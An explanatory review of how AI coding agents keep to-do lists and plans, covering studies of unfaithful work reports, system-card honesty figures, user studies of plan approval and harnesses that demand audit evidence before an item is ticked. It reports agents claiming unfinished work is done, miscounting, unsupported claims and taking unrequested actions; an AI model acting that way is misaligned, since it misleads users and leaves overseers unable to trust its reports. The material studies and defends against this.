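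The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried pushing to a branch with the expected name, again in the wrong place, and the pull request did not change. It then found the mistake, connected to the contributor's copy and pushed the changes there. Finally, it checked that the pull request contained the changes and had no conflicts.

In another case, a user asked for a dropdown menu of domains in place of a text field. The agent changed a form and the server code behind it, built the program successfully and reported "All changes are in place". It had overlooked the controls on the same page for adding and editing entries directly in the list, which still used text fields. The successful build showed only that the program compiled, not that every domain field had been changed.

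In both cases the agent had done real work and had genuine evidence of it. In the first case, checking off a to-do item "Push the changes" would have looked justified because a push had succeeded. Someone had to look at the pull request itself to catch the error.

The conditions in the table's third row can be harder to check. One agent had to make sure a database had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before creating the indexes, and neither test had covered such a table.

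One error was a miscount of a to-do list itself. The project kept each pending item in its own file, and the agent added four files to the existing six. It then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent recounted and found 10. It had also written the wrong total in the project's status file, so it had to correct that too.

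### What a correction costs

Most of the problems in the 20,574 sessions did no damage to code or other systems. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of all episodes, not only those about misreporting, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust for the developer. The log showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes, it corrected itself without an objection. Many of the other problems may also have been resolved, since people are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it now works.

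*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes what followed 286 cases of misreporting. On average, users sent 4.3 more messages and the agent worked for another 12.7 minutes. A few long cases raise these averages. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, while the longest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes.

The times exclude the gap between the agent's answer and the user's next message, so they leave out most of the time the user spent reading, testing and working out what was wrong. But they include the time the agent took to finish the work. The agent with the pull request would have needed some of that time even if it had pushed to the right place initially.

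Users were also less happy. A language model labelled 40.28% of their messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The share was still 30.71% after the researchers left out the first complaint. Some of this annoyance was surely about software that still didn't work, and users would have felt it even if the agent had reported the failure honestly.

### A sample that includes accurate reports

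The same researchers also drew a random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions, regardless of whether anyone had complained. They took one report from each session where they could and kept the 435 that fitted the study. One researcher compared every report with the log, and another checked the judgments. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

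The random sample shows how common bad reports are, which a collection of complaints can't. It also suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. The researchers started from 1,221 complaints, or about one for every five of the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions. In the random sample, more than one session in three had a bad report, even though only one report from each session was read. The comparison is rough because the two studies define misreporting somewhat differently.

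A single unsupported detail in a long report, or a wrong explanation of a bug, is enough for a session to count toward the 37%, so the figure isn't the share of sessions in which agents falsely claimed to have finished. The study gives no figure for how many of the 162 reports overstated success. It also counts a claim as unfaithful if the agent had too little evidence for it, even though the claim might be true.

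The sample is also limited to developers who chose to publish their sessions between January and April 2026, and most of those sessions used Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. The rate could be quite different in companies' private code or with models from late 2026.

The researchers built FaithDetector using the patterns from the admitted cases. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, which receives a report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and judges each one, giving the supporting evidence. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that 484 claims were unfaithful and 1,872 were faithful, which gives the counts below.

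| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple question | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, and the simple question scored 80.42%. Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms, and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector flagged an agent's false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the user had to press a "Load more" button. In another report, it flagged the claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators had accepted that claim because the command normally creates the file.

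These results are much more encouraging than those of Advani's model judges, whose verdicts were easily swayed by a confident closing message. FaithDetector can compare the message with the agent's actions. But the same team developed the categories, annotated the reports and built the detector, so the detector may repeat some of the annotators' mistakes. It also needs a complete log, which many exported chats lack.

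### What the developers measure

The companies that make the models can examine far more sessions than outside researchers can. They publish some of their findings in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Several of these findings concern honesty, but they are based on different measures, and none directly shows how often agents tick off tasks they haven't finished.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also made up slightly more factual claims.

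For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had Claude screen 886 everyday Claude Code sessions. The most frequent problem was stating unverified guesses as fact, which Claude found 41 times, or about once in 22 sessions. This is far below the 37% in the SWE-chat sample, but Claude was looking for conspicuous mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, while the SWE-chat researchers checked every claim they could. Claude's looser search would find fewer errors even if the models were equally good.

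According to a vendor's blog (Digital Applied, 2026), the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand and come from one of Anthropic's own tests. Fable 5 still made many false claims on OverclaimBench, so a low rate on one honesty test doesn't guarantee honesty in every kind of report.

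Newer models aren't always more honest. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to state something it knows to be false.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions a related problem in coding. GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by taking actions nobody asked for, although OpenAI says this remains rare. An agent may accurately describe the unrequested work it does, so this isn't a measure of false reporting.

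The card also describes a method that could produce a better one. In a deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the final answer and has the new model write another. A second system labels the new answers, and OpenAI calculates what share of them have a given problem. The published example concerns prohibited content in ChatGPT, and includes an estimate that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's rules on harassment. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

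A developer could do the same with coding sessions by having a new model write the final report and comparing that report with the log. This would cover every session, whether or not the user complained. But the new model would be describing an older model's work, and it might be more or less careful when describing its own.

### Plan files in public repositories

Some developers publish an agent's plan files along with the project's code. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 public software projects on GitHub for such files in May 2026. They looked in the folders where they expected Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini to store plans.

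They found 85 files in ten projects, or about one project in 3,700. Of these, 66 came from a single project, a set of Salesforce tools for a code editor, and one developer had contributed 64 of them. The collection therefore shows the habits of very few people.

Plans are probably much more common than the search results suggest. Developers can keep them on their own machines, delete them after use or store them in another folder. For example, the search would have missed most plans written with OpenAI's `PLANS.md` method because it didn't cover folders for Codex.

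The average plan had 876 words, far more than a typical to-do list. Abubakar and colleagues sorted the plans' sections by content and found implementation steps in 54 of the 85 plans, the files or places to change in 46, and tests or other checks in 40. They recommend that every plan contain all three. More than half of the plans didn't meet that standard, since 45 had no section on how to check the work.

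One plan with such checks describes moving a project's automated tests from one service to another. It names the files involved, divides the move into stages, and requires the agent to run the tests and show that the new service works before switching off the old one. A user could hold the agent to that condition more easily than to an item like "Migrate the tests".

Of the 85 files, 78 appear in only one commit (a saved set of changes), and seven were revised later. The public history therefore contains almost no record of agents ticking off items or changing a plan as they learned more, though they may have done so before the developer committed the file. Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most of the files were temporary task records that nobody maintained afterwards.

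Abubakar and colleagues point out that it is still unknown whether the plans improved the work. They suggest comparing changes with and without a plan in the Salesforce project by how quickly maintainers accepted them and how often maintainers later undid them, accounting for each change's author and size. But one developer supplied nearly all the plans in that project, and people tend to write plans for difficult work. If changes with plans took longer to be accepted, the difficulty of the tasks could fully explain the delay.

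## Studies of people who watch and edit an agent's plan

A visible plan could help a person when they approve it before the work starts, when they follow the run, and when they return to a finished run. Researchers have studied all three situations, mostly in small experiments where each participant tried two interfaces. Participants usually preferred the interface that showed them more of the plan or the run. There is much less evidence that they caught more mistakes or ended up with better work. None of the studies tested a live checklist separately from the rest of the interface.

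### Approving a plan before the work starts

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magentic-UI* that users and agents should agree on a plan before work begins. Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The system first writes a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agents start only once the user accepts the plan. During the run, a progress bar shows how many steps are finished.

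Mozannar and colleagues expect four benefits from involving the user in planning. The user can clear up a misunderstanding before a run that might take hours. The user can also add knowledge that the agent lacks. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. In some fields, the user may plan better than the agent. Finally, a user who knows the plan can watch the run less closely.

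The last benefit depends on the agent following the plan, and the agents that Jia and colleagues studied often did not. A user who approved the plan and then looked away could easily miss this.

Mozannar and colleagues present the four benefits as hypotheses. They evaluated Magentic-UI with standard benchmarks, simulated users, qualitative studies of real users, and safety tests. Tests with simulated users can show whether extra information helps an agent finish its task, but not whether a busy person would notice a bad step in a plan.

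Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have a Plan Mode, in which the agent works out a plan with the user before it changes anything. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built one for Microsoft Excel and tested it with 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each participant did one task with Plan Mode and a similar task without it. Some made a budget and a schedule, and the others used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. Both conditions used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

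In Plan Mode, the agent asked what the user wanted and then proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user could add, delete, reorder or rewrite steps, or run the plan only up to a chosen step. As the agent worked, each step's status changed from pending to in progress to done.

| Measure | With Plan Mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
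| Average turns per task | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Average turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Average tokens the model wrote (approximate) | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Participants very satisfied with the result | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Participants who got what they were aiming for | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Planning added about a minute and a half per task, but participants spent fewer turns changing the finished spreadsheet, and the model wrote about a third less. The spreadsheets were similar in what they contained, such as tables, charts and categories of expenses, and in which columns participants used to choose a holiday or film. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether the formulas were correct, so it's unclear from this study whether Plan Mode led to fewer errors.

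Most of the change seems to have come from the agent's questions, which an agent could ask without showing a plan. On average, participants stated 4.1 requirements in answer to a question and 0.7 after seeing the plan.

Ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it in the plan pane. Yet 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps, and participants preferred Plan Mode on almost every questionnaire item about creativity and collaboration. Kumar and colleagues conclude that controls can be valuable even when people don't use them. They cite an earlier data-analysis study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which people felt more in control with tools for steering an AI system but performed no better.

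The preference for Plan Mode was strong among people making budgets and schedules, and much weaker among those choosing a holiday or film. Nine participants who began both tasks with an unusually long list of requirements enjoyed working more without Plan Mode. Participants had seen a demonstration of Plan Mode's special features, and the other version was a familiar chat window, so both may have influenced their opinions. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added Plan Mode to Excel.

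### Repairing a faulty plan

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, gave people plans that could contain errors and asked them to correct the plans and find the right answer. Their system, AMBIPOM, draws a plan as a diagram in which boxes are subtasks for specialised agents and arrows show which subtasks need the results of others. The 13 participants came from one industrial research lab and used language models every day. Each answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born or how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average.

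For four of the questions, participants used a basic version of the system. They could edit the boxes and arrows by hand, or describe a change in writing and have the model redo the whole plan. For the other four, they could also ask the model to revise only a selected part, or to merge or split subtasks.

The extra tools made editing the diagram feel easier. Participants rated the mental effort at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the basic version. But their results were no better. The published rates work out to 37 correct answers out of 52 with the basic tools and 33 with the full set, a gap that could easily be chance. Both versions displayed the plan, so the comparison doesn't show whether having a plan helped.

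He and colleagues also graded each final plan from 0 to 3 by how many essential steps it contained. The averages were 2.90 and 2.81, so the 104 plans lacked only about 15 essential steps in total, but participants still ended up with 34 wrong answers. At least 19 of these must have come from plans with all the essential steps, even if every incomplete plan led to a wrong answer. Checking the plans for those steps would not have revealed these errors. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models would probably make fewer errors in carrying out the steps.

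In a study by He and colleagues, ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and repair the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible-looking ones without checking. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, since the full study took between 70 minutes and nearly three hours. At the same time, participants came to trust the model's merging and splitting tools more. A user who approves plans all day might become less careful in the same way, although this study didn't follow anyone for that long.

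*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how far people trust such plans. Its 248 participants, many more than in any other study here, worked with an agent on six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. The study examined how users' involvement at each stage affected both their trust and the agent's performance.

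In a study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people and agents worked well together when the plan was good and the user took part in the execution where necessary. But users easily misjudged agents whose plans seemed plausible. The study calls this "mistrust", apparently meaning misplaced trust rather than a lack of trust. Kumar and colleagues cite it as a finding about incorrect plans that look plausible. This is a problem for any system that relies on the user's approval, because users are most likely to approve a faulty plan when the fault is hard to see.

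### Following the run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for people who supervise several agents at once. The interface shows each agent's reasoning and tool calls as a feed, along with a timeline, the files the agent has produced and the commands it has run. The researchers timed eight people as they looked for information in recordings of two agents' work. One agent had trained an image classifier, and the other had repeatedly revised a prompt for answering medical questions.

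Each participant viewed one recording in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two interfaces were equally fast (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though a single score of 50% accounts for some of that gap.

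These measures of performance are more informative than ratings, but the researchers asked specific questions and gave participants guidance on where to look. A user following a real run has to notice problems without being prompted. The runs had also already finished, so participants could not redirect the agents. Zhao and colleagues say live human steering still needs testing.

A separate experiment tested automatic steering without human participants. Small open models had to create 15 files from a simulated patient's records. When some files were missing, a larger model compared the agent's work with the task and sent the agent a description of the remaining work. After one such check, the share of runs with all the files rose from 44% to 78% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 92% to 98% for one with 9 billion. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed. Part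 of the gain may have come from simply giving the agent a second chance.

People did redirect agents in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Professional designers shared a canvas in the design program Figma with an agent that built web pages one visible step at a time. In the first of two experiments, ten designers could watch the agent work, and five noticed before it finished that it had misunderstood the task. One designer found the visible work easier to follow than a written explanation: "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening."

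The first agent couldn't tell the designers' changes from its own. It sometimes misread or undid a designer's edit. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening, even when they could see a problem, because a correction might not last.

For the second experiment, Son and colleagues built an agent called CLEO, which tracks who changed what. Twelve designers used it for two tasks and met the researchers on another day to discuss recordings of their sessions. The designers gave CLEO 255 requests. The table shows what they did while it worked. They often did several of these during the same request.

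| What the designer did | Requests | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 179 | 70.2% |
| Left the agent to work alone | 177 | 69.4% |
| Edited or reused the agent's work while it continued | 86 | 33.7% |
| Gave a new instruction | 68 | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 18 | 7.1% |

Designers intervened in 27 requests because the agent had misunderstood the task, and in 39 because the quality of its work had become too poor. They also intervened when a half-finished design gave them a new idea or when they wanted part of the result sooner. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often watched from start to finish and held back even when they saw a reason to step in, so a new user's silence doesn't necessarily mean that the work is going well.

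The study had no comparison with an agent whose steps were hidden, so it can't show that watching led to better designs. The designers were also looking at the canvas itself, where they could see if a button was misplaced. A tick beside "Add the button" on a to-do list wouldn't show where the button was.

### How a correction reaches the agent

Whether a correction works depends partly on when the agent reads it. The systems in these studies handle this in different ways.

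| System | What the user changes | When the agent takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Mode for Excel | A step in the plan pane | When the user starts the plan or its next part |
| Magentic-UI | A later step, while the run is paused | When the user resumes the run |
| AgentGUI | The description of the task | After the agent finishes its current turn |
| AgentGUI | Nothing directly; the user sends a message | At once, by interrupting the current turn |
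| CLEO | The design itself, or a spoken instruction | Before its next round of actions |

Suppose the web shop's user notices that the list has no item for cancelling the subscriptions at the old provider. The user could add one, edit the plan file or send a message.

If the user adds an item in the display, the harness can change the stored plan without calling the model. In Excel's Plan Mode, one agent writes the plan and another carries it out. The second agent can read the plan and update the status of each step, but it has no tool for rewriting the steps, so it can't erase the user's edits. With TodoWrite, the model's next rewrite of the list would delete the user's item unless the harness had first shown the model the new version.

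A user's edit to a plan file doesn't reach the agent until the agent reopens the file or the harness inserts the new text into the context. Until then, the agent may keep working from an old copy, even though the user can see the correction in the saved file. A short message asking the agent to reread the file would avoid this.

The harness can add a user's message to the end of the context, which is probably the quickest option. But the agent may act on the message without updating its list, and the display would then still show six items, none of them for the subscriptions.

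AMBIPOM users can change a plan by sending a written request to a planner, which rewrites the plan, or by editing it by hand without involving the model. Participants using the basic version felt that edits by hand matched their intentions better (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for written requests), although written requests took less mental effort. They likened having the model redo the whole plan to rolling dice.

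In a separate test, He and colleagues damaged working plans for mathematics problems and then asked the model in writing to repair them. When the repair required adding a missing step and the model could see the whole plan, the repaired plan produced the right answer in 86% of cases. The rate fell to 13% when the model saw only the part the user had selected, and rose to 38% when it could also see the rest of the plan but not change it. For rewording an existing step, limiting the request to the selected part worked about as well as giving the model the whole plan.

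In CLEO, the user can also correct the agent by changing the work. After each round of actions, the system separates the user's changes from the agent's. It revises the plan only if the user's changes conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Son and colleagues recommend that an agent also update its remaining steps when the user completes one of them. A coding agent would need to make a similar update if its user cancelled the subscriptions while it was still replacing the calls to the old provider.

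### Reading a run on return

When an agent works for hours, the user often sees only the result and whatever record the agent leaves. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who regularly gave agents tasks this long. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. Their written plans set the general task but didn't specify which ideas the agent would pursue or how it would resolve ambiguities.

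One interviewee checked that an agent had followed the plan and only later found a programming error that affected the result. Another discovered by accident that an experiment had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. A third found that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. An agent could make any of these mistakes while completing every item on a reasonable to-do list.

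Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which displays a finished run as a tree with the user's research goal at the root. Its branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the reasons it recorded. Users can arrange the papers, hypotheses and experiments from a run in a table or on a timeline, for example, and trace each one back to the decision that produced it.

Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals. An agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, most of which were papers it had found. Each researcher then had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review the other in a standard workspace, which had a chat beside a document viewer. In both, they could read the full record and ask the agent questions.

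Participants rated their ability to understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Median workload, on a scale of 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace. All 14 participants felt more confident about what to do next when using Atlas. Three preferred the standard workspace for keeping track of where they were, mostly because they were still learning Atlas.

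The standard workspace also contained the directions that the agent had ruled out, but participants had trouble finding them in a long chat. This suggests that the arrangement of a record matters as well as its content. A to-do list typically shows only the direction the agent took, but in a research task the ones it rejected may be just as important to the user.

These results are participants' own assessments. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether people found more errors with Atlas, and they say their study doesn't establish that Atlas helps people verify an agent's work better. Participants could have felt they understood a run and still missed a serious mistake in it. The reasons in the tree are also the agent's own account of its decisions.

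Six participants then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them had thought from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but saw in the tree that the agent had failed to get the intended data. This is one case from a small trial, but it is the clearest example in these studies of someone using a better record of the run to correct a false impression of success.

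### Early correction and false assurance

The results suggest that a visible plan helps people find some kinds of error but is nearly useless for finding others. A plausible plan can therefore let people catch errors early, as supporters say, and also make them trust work they should check, as critics fear.

A user can look at a plan and see that the agent has misunderstood the request or forgotten a step, but none of these small studies shows that an ordinary user with a plan catches more errors than one without. AMBIPOM's participants started with plans that could contain errors and ended with nearly complete ones, but they knew that correcting the plan was their job. In the Plan Mode study, where nobody had planted any errors, most participants accepted the first plan unchanged, and the final spreadsheets were about the same as those made without a plan.

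Faults in the execution don't appear in the plan. The wrong sample size, the missing data and at least 19 of AMBIPOM's wrong answers were all compatible with a sensible plan. With errors like these, a user reassured by the plan is worse off than one who stays suspicious and checks the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* gives the best evidence that this happens, because it had the most participants and measured both their performance and their trust in the agent.

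Users' feeling of control in the Plan Mode study is weaker evidence of false assurance, because people can reasonably like having an edit button they don't need. The users' confidence would be misplaced only if they had accepted plans with faults they failed to notice, and the study didn't measure that.

Running only part of a plan may be a better safeguard than approval alone, because the user can inspect completed work before the agent builds on it. Only six of the 24 participants in the Plan Mode study used this option. More users might choose it on longer tasks, where mistakes matter more than in a ten-minute spreadsheet task.

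A live checklist could also affect people differently from a plan they approve once. Each tick seems to be new evidence of progress, but the agent reporting it may be wrong. None of these studies isolates that effect. In the Excel experiment, the changing statuses came with the agent's questions, an editable plan and the option to stop partway. Both versions of AMBIPOM displayed a plan. The designers working with CLEO watched the design take shape, and *AgentGUI* and *Atlas* compared whole interfaces.

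An experiment could isolate the checklist's effect by showing the same run to two groups, one with the checklist and one without. The researchers could falsely mark some items as done and ask participants to stop the agent as soon as they suspected a problem. They could then compare how many real problems each group caught, how quickly, and how often each group stopped an agent that was doing fine.

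## Systems that require evidence before an item is ticked

Some harnesses let an agent tick an item only if a test, a second model or an inspection of the result supports it. One such system completed 29 percentage points more tasks than a plain agent running on the same model, but the system also changed how the agent planned, remembered and retried. In an experiment that switched a final check on and off separately, the check added 1.7 to 3.3 points.

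### A list on which everything starts as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for building web applications over many sessions. Claude had been failing at this in two ways. It tried to build the whole application at once, ran out of context, and left the next session with a half-finished, undocumented feature. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done. According to ericfode's summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents also marked individual features as complete without testing them from start to finish. Their code tests passed, but the features failed on screen.

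In the first session of Anthropic's harness, the agent expands the user's request into a file of required features. For a copy of the claude.ai chat site, the file listed more than 200, each with test steps and a `passes` field set to `false`. To test the "New Chat" button, the agent has to click it, see that a new conversation opens, and find that conversation in the sidebar. In each later session, the agent reads a progress file and the history of saved changes, builds one feature, tests it in a browser as a user would, and only then sets `passes` to `true`.

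An agent that sees 140 features still marked `false` can't easily conclude that the project is finished. For the web shop, the item "Replace the calls" might become "A customer can pay with a saved card", with a final step of checking that the payment appears in the new provider's records.

However, the agent still sets the `passes` field itself. It may change no other field, and panqiwei's *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, another summary, explains that agents make fewer stray edits to JSON, a structured data format, than to ordinary text documents. The browser tool couldn't easily detect alert boxes drawn by the browser itself, so an agent could miss a fault in a feature that used one.

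### Five kinds of support for a tick

Checks differ in how much they rely on the agent's own account. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with invented errors from the web shop as examples. Here, the shop has 8,000 stored customers.

| Support for the tick | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | The agent sees eleven tests fail and leaves "Run the tests" open | The agent ticks "Migrate stored customers" without running its script |
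| A note of evidence, such as a command and its output | The agent never ran the script, so it has no command to cite | The script printed "Done" but moved only 1,000 customers |
| A second model that reads the record | An earlier query listed 8,000 customers, and the script processed 1,000 | The agent never searched one folder with calls to the old provider, and the record doesn't mention that folder |
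| An automatic test | The new client charges €1,999 for an order of €19.99 | Subscribers pay twice, because no test covers subscriptions at the old provider |
| An inspection of the final state | The old provider's account still contains active subscriptions | The agent charged real cards to try out the client, then refunded them, so the balances look right |

An evidence note is more reliable than the agent's word only if a person or the harness checks that the log contains the action the note cites. Without that check, the agent can invent the note as easily as it can tick an unfinished item.

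Claude Code has a built-in version of the third check, the `/goal` command, described in Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. The user types a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and Claude keeps working until a second, small model judges that the condition holds. This model reads the conversation after each turn but can't open files or run commands, so if Claude says it ran the tests but shows no output, the model has only that statement as evidence. Anthropic therefore advises users to state how Claude should prove the result and what must not change along the way. A user who wants a firmer check can have Claude Code run a script at the end of every turn.

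The order is only a rough guide, because an inspection of the final state often uses a model too, and that model can misread good evidence. A simple test of the right thing can also be more useful than an inspection that misses it.

### An auditor that controls the ticks

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates keeping the list from doing the work. The harness runs in rounds and has three roles. A manager keeps the list and writes the next subtask, including what counts as success and what must stay unchanged. An executor does the subtask in a fresh context and reports back. An auditor, also in a fresh context, gets the report but not the executor's reasoning or tool calls. It inspects the files, programs or screens itself and sends its findings to the manager.

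The manager gives each record one of four statuses: completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It may mark a record as completed only if clean evidence from an audit supports it. The auditor isn't allowed to change the work it is inspecting. If it does, the harness detects the change, and the manager can no longer use the auditor's report to mark a record as completed.

In the web shop, the manager could require that every customer at the old provider also exists at the new one. The executor reports that it has moved all 8,000. The auditor counts 7,700 at the new provider, so "Migrate stored customers" stays pending and moving the 300 missing customers becomes the next subtask.

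Each record also keeps a reference to the audit evidence behind its status. A user who doubts a tick can go straight to the two customer counts instead of searching the whole trajectory. But the reference doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sufficient. In the pull request case, the agent that updated the wrong branch could have cited a real and successful push.

Ma and colleagues at Alibaba tested the harness mainly with the company's own model, Qwen 3.7-Plus. In the first two comparisons below, Claude Code was the executor and every role used the same model.

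| Benchmark | Plain agent | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens compared with plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

WeaveBench has 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line. The plain agent completed about 59 of them and the full harness about 92. Both had the same access to the test machine, so this is a fair comparison of the two complete systems.

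The OSWorld comparison is less even because the plain agent's official score comes from a setting that allows one action at a time, while the harness could switch between the screen and the command line. The same difference affects a test with Claude Opus 4.7, in which completed tasks rose from 7 to 12 out of 34.

### More than a stricter tick

These gains can't all be credited to the auditor, because the harness also gives the agent a fresh context for each subtask, a separate manager and up to 25 rounds. On WeaveBench, the auditor used 19.4% of the tokens and the manager 2.8%. The executor alone used about 1.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, so part of the gain probably comes from doing more work. The audits presumably prompted some of that work by finding gaps.

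On Terminal-Bench, the executor used only about 41% as many tokens as the plain agent, and the success rate still rose. The executor probably used fewer tokens because it didn't have to carry a long history from round to round.

Ma and colleagues also report scores for 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, on which Qwen's average rose from 0.524 to 0.733 with the harness. About 97% of that rise came from six tasks on which the plain agent had scored 0.04 or less. On the other 11, Qwen scored higher with the harness on five and lower on six. The harness seems to have helped mainly on tasks where the plain agent had almost completely failed.

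In one published case, an agent without the harness retried an unresponsive dialog in Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, for more than 400 steps. With the harness, which recorded that the dialog didn't work, later executors collected the missing evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92, an improvement that had little to do with ticking items.

Another case is meant to illustrate auditing. The task was to apply heading styles to a document using the LibreOffice word processor. The plain agent edited the file's underlying code instead. The headings looked right, but the agent scored zero because it hadn't followed the required procedure. In the harness's run, the executor used LibreOffice and the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings. The work was correct, so the auditor had no false tick to block. An auditor that looked only at the finished file might have accepted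 the plain agent's version too.

### Switching the final check on and off

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a check more directly in *OneDayAgent*. OneDayAgent handles everyday requests such as writing a report or preparing slides. It splits a request into up to six subtasks, carries them out and combines the results. A verifier then compares the finished product with the original request, and the agent repairs any part that is missing or inconsistent.

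Four versions, all using the model GLM-5.2, ran on the same 104 tasks. A judging model scored each result from 0 to 1.

| Version | Average score | Minutes per task | Tasks scored zero | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor checking | 0.771 | 27.6 | 9 | – |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 3 | – |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 2 | 3.9% |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 5 | 8.6% |

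On its own, the check raised the average by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, as much as splitting the task did, and it took only two extra minutes. But some of this gain is probably due to chance. At a repair rate of 3.9%, the agent repaired about four products, yet seven fewer tasks scored zero. At least three of those must have improved for another reason, most likely the usual variation between runs.

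When the agent already split its tasks, adding the check raised the score by another 1.7 points and the average time by about 15 minutes. The number of zero scores rose from three to five. In *Harness-of-Harness*, passing test results to the planner added 6.3 points, but the agent used those results to guide new rounds of development. Checking probably helps more when the agent has time to act on what it finds.

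The verifier in OneDayAgent looks at the original request as well as the subtasks' results. For the web shop, it might therefore detect that nobody cancelled the old subscriptions, even if cancelling them was never on the list.

### Checking what must stay the same

A to-do list records what the agent should change, but users also care about what the agent leaves alone. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a project briefing by a day. The agent must change the calendar entry and the announcement to the team without changing a flight that is already booked.

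The TaskVM prototype shows the user, side by side, the values the user wants, the facts the agent must preserve, and what the applications currently display. A task counts as done only if the display matches both the wanted values and the preserved facts. A separate verifier checks this on fresh screenshots, without seeing the executing agent's reasoning. It also looks for visible evidence that the agent made the change, so that something that was already true isn't counted as the agent's work.

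In the web shop, the user could ask TaskVM to preserve each customer's next billing date. Suppose the import moves all 8,000 customers but resets their dates to today. The migration then fails the check, but the verifier will miss the fault if the billing dates don't appear on any screen it inspects.

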